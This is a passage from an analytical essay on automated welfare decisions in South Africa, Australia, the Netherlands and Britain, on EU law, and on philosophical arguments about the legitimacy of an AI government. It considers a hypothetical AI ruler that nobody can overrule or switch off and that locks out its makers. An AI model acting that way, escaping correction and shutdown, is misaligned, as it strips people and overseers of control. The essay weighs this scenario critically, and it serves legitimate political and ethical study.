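Winning in court has so far changed little for applicants. The income threshold was still R624 in August 2026, according to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026), while the food poverty line had risen to R855. Damons reports that the appeal court had not ruled by 25 November, and that the Treasury had insisted on waiting for the ruling before a permanent income-support policy could go forward. The government has extended the existing grant until March 2028.

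The penalties were light compared with the harm. In Australia, a royal commission reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". An official inquiry later found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct, but it couldn't punish those who had left. The state repaid the money and settled two class actions, at taxpayers' expense. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 over the childcare scandal, but the same four parties formed the next government. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, but that money stayed within the state.

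### Britain's test of a model that selects claims

Britain is now testing a similar system. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, and checks doubtful claims through Targeted Case Reviews. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026), the department is testing an AI model that identifies claims for review, while staff make all the decisions.

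For several years the DWP has used a model to score requests for advances, which are loans that new claimants can get before their first payment. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the model scored around a million people in one year. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the department's top official told members of parliament that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. If the model scored a million requests in each of those years, those 7,000 were about one in 430 of the requests it scored.

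The saving must be weighed against the burden on people with genuine requests. Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* reports that the model was three times as effective as manual sampling at finding high-risk claims, but disproportionately referred older people and non-UK nationals for review. A caseworker examines every flagged request, so none is refused automatically, but the review still delays genuine ones.

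Several institutions have examined the advances model. The department publishes its own fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, based on statistical analysis that it describes as experimental. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the National Audit Office, which scrutinises government spending, noted that the department was checking the model's fairness every week because of evidence of bias involving older claimants. In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects EU citizens' rights in Britain, published a review that drew on the department's assessment and on reports by the National Audit Office and the data protection regulator (IMA, 2026). Having several watchdogs helps, but if they rely on the same internal analysis, they could all miss a mistake in it.

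Parliament has had less success. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals proved justified, and how the rates differed between groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister Lilian Greenwood replied that the department doesn't use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That is consistent with the advances model, because a caseworker stands between the model and any investigation. But the reply contained none of the figures Spencer asked for, so Parliament could not use it to judge how the models treat different groups.

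The new test could produce good evidence if the department also reviewed a random sample of claims and published both sets of results by group. The comparison would show whether the model finds more errors than random selection does, and which groups' errors it misses. Underpayments need particular attention. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* points out that reviews can also find that somebody is getting too little, but a model trained only to find overpayments would not select people for being underpaid.

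### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. Before first using such a system, an authority must assess its effects on fundamental rights and register its use in an EU database. The authority must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These people must be able to override or stop the system, and its design must help them stay aware of automation bias. These rules are stricter than requiring someone to sign each decision, but they fall short of Green's proposal because an authority doesn't have to provide evidence that its reviewers improve the decisions.

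Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but in May the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring many systems already in use into compliance. The Act's ban on certain kinds of social scoring has applied since February 2025. It covers scoring in which an authority treats people badly because of unrelated or disproportionate judgements about their behaviour.

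The Act also leaves out software that runs entirely on rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging would probably have fallen outside it, and the South African bank check might have too, even though both did more harm than most machine learning in government has.

The General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, covers hand-coded rules as well. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. An agency might try to avoid this by having an official press a button, as the Dutch student-grant office did in the 1980s. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it.

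But Article 22 allows automated decisions when a national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. A government with a majority in parliament can therefore authorise its own automated decisions. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU, then loosened it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most automated decisions as long as people can contest them and ask for a human to intervene.

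Both EU laws let each member state decide whether its public authorities can be fined. The rights these laws create mostly concern how an authority applies its rules to a person. Someone with an income of €620 a month could get an explanation, a human review and accurate data, and still receive a correct refusal because the income limit is €600.

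## Whether equal shares are enough without an equal say

An agency may be correct to refuse an applicant at €620, but the applicant can still complain that the €600 limit is too low. A generous AI could remove the reason for that complaint. Suppose an AI runs a country's taxes, benefits, public services and planning rules, gives everyone the same ample income and makes no errors. People can write to it, and it considers every letter. But they have no vote, and nobody can overrule it, replace it or switch it off.

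In the three-person tax model, each citizen got 144 when machines did all the work and a majority controlled the tax. This AI would also give each citizen 144. A formula that scores a society only by its citizens' shares gives both societies the same score. Rawls's full theory would not, because it puts political liberties first. If something is still unfair under the AI, the unfairness must come from people's relationships with their ruler or with one another.

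Equal shares also leave a government plenty to decide. Suppose the AI plans to build flats on the market square in Ana's town, and she would rather keep the square. The flats won't make her poorer, and she may be wrong about what is best for the town. People with equal incomes can also disagree about whether farmers should be allowed to keep hens in cages, or whether doctors should be allowed to help patients die.

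### Danaher's argument from participation and understanding

The standard argument against such a system comes from Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). It concerns legitimacy, the property that a public decision-making process needs in order to exercise authority over people rightfully. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
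- Increasing reliance on algorithms leaves people less room to do either.
- Reliance on algorithms is therefore a threat to legitimacy.

People who judge a procedure only by its results will reject the first premise. Danaher replies that they might have to approve of treating a witness cruelly if this led to a more accurate verdict. He also rejects judging by procedure alone, since a respectful process can end in disaster. He prefers to weigh both procedure and results. On that view, good results could in principle outweigh the loss of participation. Automation may even make procedures fairer. Danaher reports, without endorsing, Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automation protects minorities from officials' prejudices, and that a privileged majority may dislike it for that reason.

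People also disagree about how much citizens need to understand. Danaher considers software that picks out likely tax evaders, and argues that citizens must be able to scrutinise the factors it uses, though not every detail, rather than just know its purpose. Danaher gives the example of Amazon warehouses where software assigns each item to any shelf with free space. The workers know that this is efficient, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. Trade secrets, machine learning and layers of interacting programs could put citizens in a similar position.

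Few citizens fully understand their present governments either. Hardly anyone can follow a whole tax code, so people rely on journalists, opposition parties and courts to examine it for them. *Beyond transparency* (2025) argues that common ways of explaining algorithms leave the public dependent on officials and AI experts. One common way is to tell an applicant what would have changed the decision, such as having €20 less income. The paper proposes that governments instead justify the whole system by standards that come from politics, so that the public can contest them.

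The AI that gives everyone equal shares could be easy to understand, because "everyone gets the same" is a simple rule. It could also publish clear reasons for building on the square. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) treats opacity as a defect in legitimacy no matter how accurate the system is, but this AI would not be opaque. Ana would still have no part in the decision, so Danaher's argument applies to her only if participation matters separately from understanding.

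### Duties that may not bind an algorithm

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher's account of opacity is too simple, because opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads rulers to violate their obligations to the public and the public's rights. For example, an official who rejects Ana's objection without giving a reason wrongs her because officials owe people reasons, whereas a landslide that buries the square has no duties to her. Volkov argues that algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense either. Rule by algorithms may still be illegitimate, but critics would need a different explanation of why.

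The reply is less convincing when people choose to use the algorithm. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using an automated system can violate those duties. A minister who hired an official sworn to silence would still owe applicants an explanation, and the same seems true of a minister who buys software that can't give one.

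Somebody also has to build the AI, own its data centres and replace its broken parts. If nobody can overrule the AI, its engineers can't make it answer Ana, but they may be at fault for having built it that way. After a century those engineers would all be dead, and if robots also did all the repairs, it would be hard to name any living person who owed Ana an explanation. Volkov's reply would be strongest then, but a minister choosing software today can't use that reply as an excuse.

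### Equality between citizens

Relational equality is the view that equality depends on whether people relate to one another as equals, and not only on their shares. In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) argues that egalitarian justice should end oppression and create a community whose members stand in relations of equality. Equal incomes don't ensure such relations. A gay couple with plenty of money may have no right to marry, and a rich wheelchair user may be unable to enter a courthouse.

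Anderson also argues that compensating people for bad luck can express contemptuous pity. Suppose the AI aimed at equal welfare instead of equal income, and sent Ben an extra €200 a month with a letter saying that his talents were among the lowest in town. His welfare might then equal Ana's, but the AI would have marked him as her inferior. Anderson would instead guarantee all law-abiding citizens access to the social conditions of their freedom, which they could claim as equals.

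In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) uses a similar idea to defend democracy. Kolodny argues that democracy is justified because it is an important part of a society in which nobody is socially above or below anyone else, not because it gives people what they want or makes them self-governing.

One reply is that an AI isn't a person, so if nobody has a vote, Ana and Ben have the same power as everyone else, as well as the same income. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, makes a similar point about an imaginary "algocrat", an AI that rules by its own judgement of justice and the common good. Unlike a dictator, it would not live among its subjects or expect social privileges. *Democracy and Social Equality* questions Kolodny's kind of argument even for human rulers, arguing that any connection between unequal political power and social inequality is contingent.

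The reply about AI works only if no person holds power through the AI. Suppose 50 engineers maintain an AI that governs 10 million people. If they can change its objective, they have power over everyone else, even if they never use that power. If they can't, they may still be able to threaten to stop maintaining it, and the owner of the data centres could threaten to cut the electricity. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that algorithms already give technology executives influence over domestic politics, and that states can't effectively hold them accountable for it.

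An AI that left no human in a superior position would therefore have to maintain itself and lock out its makers. But society would then lose its best chance of correcting a mistake the makers had made.

### A kind ruler that nobody controls

Republicans, in the philosophical sense, think that people are unfree if they live under a power they can't control, even if it never interferes with them. Their classic example is a slave whose kind master lets them do as they please but could withdraw that permission at any time. Philip Pettit, a leading defender of this view, calls this condition domination. As Rost summarises Pettit, a state that coerces its citizens avoids dominating them only if they have "equally shared control" over those in power. The citizens of the imaginary country have no control over those who govern them.

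Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) compares domination with Kolodny's idea of subordination. In Pettit's account, people who enjoy Kolodny's ideal have no other individual as their master. The difference could matter for an AI, which may have something like a will without being an individual in Kolodny's sense. Pettit's *On the People's Terms* (2012) distinguishes obstacles imposed by another's will from natural ones, such as a mountain in someone's way. An AI that reads Ana's letter and rejects her reasons seems closer to a will than to a mountain. Lazar also thinks some AI systems exercise power themselves, even if they are not morally responsible for what they do.

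Simpler software carries out the will of the people who write its rules. In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), the legal scholar Michael Livermore points out that replacing officials with such software removes a safeguard. Officials who object, delay or demand reasons protect the public even from an elected government, and an algorithm does none of these things. He argues that employing people to click "approve" would not restore that protection, because it depends on institutions where people can argue and refuse.

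Robert Sparrow argued that a friendly AI would dominate people as kind owners dominate their pets. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that this might not be so bad. Someone could agree that they would be less free and still accept the loss if the AI ended hunger.

Lazar rejects the republican definition of freedom, partly because nobody can eliminate every possibility of interference. Lazar instead defines liberty as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it, so the size of the risk matters. If human officials wrongly interfere with one person in 1,000 each year, and an AI with one in 100,000, people are freer under the AI by this standard.

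But the AI could also change for the worse. If the chance of this were 1% each year, the chance of it happening within fifty years would be about 39%. Voters can remove a bad government at the next election, but nobody could remove this AI. The example excludes this danger by assuming that the AI never makes errors, but some of people's unease about the example may come from being unable to ignore the risk completely. That risk would be a sensible reason to reject any real system of this kind.

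### What could give an AI the right to govern

Lazar asks what rulers use their power for, how they use it, and whether they have a right to it. The questions rest on three values: individual liberty, relational equality, and collective self-determination, which is people's joint power to shape the terms on which they live together. Suppose A rules B, C and D, and alone decides which goals are right. Even if A chooses well, the other three are not A's equals, and the group does not govern itself. Good results could outweigh this objection in a grave emergency, but Lazar thinks a society should otherwise try to remove it.

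Lazar suggests five standards for how rulers use power: authorship, transparency, consistency, accountability and resistibility. Authorship means people know the norms in advance and can influence them. Resistibility means they have a reasonable chance to resist when other limits on power fail.

Law gives people some protection almost by accident. A government that wants people to comply voluntarily with a tax law has to publish it, and people can protest by refusing to pay. An AI that controls every payment could deduct the tax without announcing a rule or giving anyone the chance to refuse.

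Lazar takes this further with Pre-Emptopolis, an imaginary online society whose software makes forbidden actions impossible. Nobody there can steal, so there is no need for a law against theft or a duty to obey it. Many theories explain authority as a right to coerce people or make laws for them, and would barely apply to Pre-Emptopolis. But its designers still chose which actions to make impossible, and one can ask what gave them the right. Lazar thinks the question remains even if the designers are dead and only algorithms govern.

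Lazar argues that the right to govern must come from the community, through democratic procedures. These procedures can also make honest mistakes easier to justify. If the AI carefully but wrongly decided to build on the town square, the townspeople would have accepted some of the risk of that mistake if they had authorised the AI, but not if a company had installed it without asking them.

The AI that distributes shares equally does well on ends, at least where shares are concerned. It could also be transparent and consistent, but nobody can hold it to account or resist it effectively. Its right to govern would depend partly on how it came to power. Even if every adult had voted for it in a referendum, the youngest of those voters would be 78 sixty years later, and most citizens would never have had a chance to accept or reject it. Constitutions also bind people who never voted on them,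 but later generations can usually amend them.

### Why choose a worse human government?

Lechterman's algocrat poses a problem for people who value democracy as a means to prosperity, peace and respect for human rights. They can object that today's AI is biased and easy to manipulate. But if engineers solved those problems and the algocrat reliably did better than elected politicians, then to be consistent, they would have to regard handing over power as a moral obligation.

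A different response is that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to rule. A doctor may be right that a patient should stop smoking, but can't lock the patient up to make them stop. Rost notes that the philosopher David Estlund calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". Even so, Estlund takes seriously, at least as a method of inquiry, the possibility that democrats have no full answer to the argument that the wise would rule better.

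Joseph Raz's theory of authority is more favourable to the algocrat. As Rost summarises it, an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. Ana would need to judge the AI's record independently, though she would not need to understand its reasoning. She could judge its record on her own income and perhaps on the local hospital, but not easily on policies with slow effects.

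Another defence of democracy is that people have an interest in seeing their society as their own work. If they don't help make its policies, they may feel alienated from it even if it is just. Lechterman finds it unclear how much this interest matters, since many people might give it up for a dramatic reduction in injustice. One vote also gives a person very little control. If everyone else in Ana's town tossed a coin to decide how to vote on the square, her vote would affect the result less than 1% of the time.

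But voters also have power as a group. Under majority rule, if all 10,000 residents want to keep the square, they can keep it. Under the AI, even a unanimous town gets its way only if the AI agrees. This seems a better argument than the one about alienation, because it doesn't depend on how anybody feels.

Some proposals would use AI to give citizens more influence. The physicist César Hidalgo suggests that each citizen could train a bot that negotiates laws with other people's bots. Jamie Susskind describes a "data democracy" that would use people's purchases, searches and travel to work out what they want. Lechterman objects that this data may reflect impulses people regret, and that both ideas neglect public debate, in which people test and revise their opinions. A citizen who can correct her bot, or withdraw consent it gave for her, retains something like a vote. An AI that infers her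 wishes from her shopping may satisfy them without giving her any control.

Whether people should accept worse results in order to have a say depends on how much worse the results are. If democracy would leave everyone with 130 instead of 144, having a say might well be worth the loss, but very few people would think it was worth a famine. None of these arguments determines when results become more important than control. A government could avoid much of the conflict by letting the AI propose policies while voters keep the power to reject them. Voters could then stop bad proposals, though they would sometimes reject good ones too.

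### Surveys on replacing politicians and officials

Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support exceeded 75% in China, but was 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain. According to a CNBC report by Sam Shead, the researchers asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. The question combined two proposals, so some people may have agreed mainly because they wanted fewer politicians. If the sample was split equally, with about 250 people per country, each national result would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

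In its 2019 survey, the university asked whether people favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and only 25% of Europeans did. The two surveys used different questions and covered different sets of countries, so the figures don't show that support doubled in two years.

People also distinguish between an AI that helps politicians and one that replaces them. In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people in Germany to judge different ways of deciding the EU's budget. Participants considered decisions by politicians the most participatory. They rated the process and results about as highly when AI and politicians decided together as when politicians decided alone, but considered an AI without human oversight less legitimate.

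Theo Araujo, Natali Helberger and colleagues studied individual decisions in *In AI We Trust?* (2020). Their 958 Dutch participants often rated automated decisions in health, justice and the media as highly as those of human experts, or higher, but were concerned about the risks to society. All four surveys predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they are a poor guide to opinion in 2026.

Even overwhelming support in a recent survey could not establish that an AI has the right to govern. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticises work on automated decisions for confusing legitimacy with public acceptance, accuracy or efficiency. A usurper, for instance, can be popular without any right to the throne. Abiri connects legitimacy more closely with public attitudes, since people must be able to recognise the power over them as rightful. But that recognition depends partly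 on receiving reasons they can understand and evaluate, and respondents asked about a hypothetical AI have hardly any.

Answering a survey also doesn't authorise an AI to govern. Respondents haven't agreed to be bound by the result, and 51% of them can't consent for the other 49%. An election can bind a minority more fairly because the losing side had a chance to win and can try again. They couldn't try again under an AI that nobody can overrule. It would stay in charge even if its support fell from 75% when it took power to 20% ten years later.
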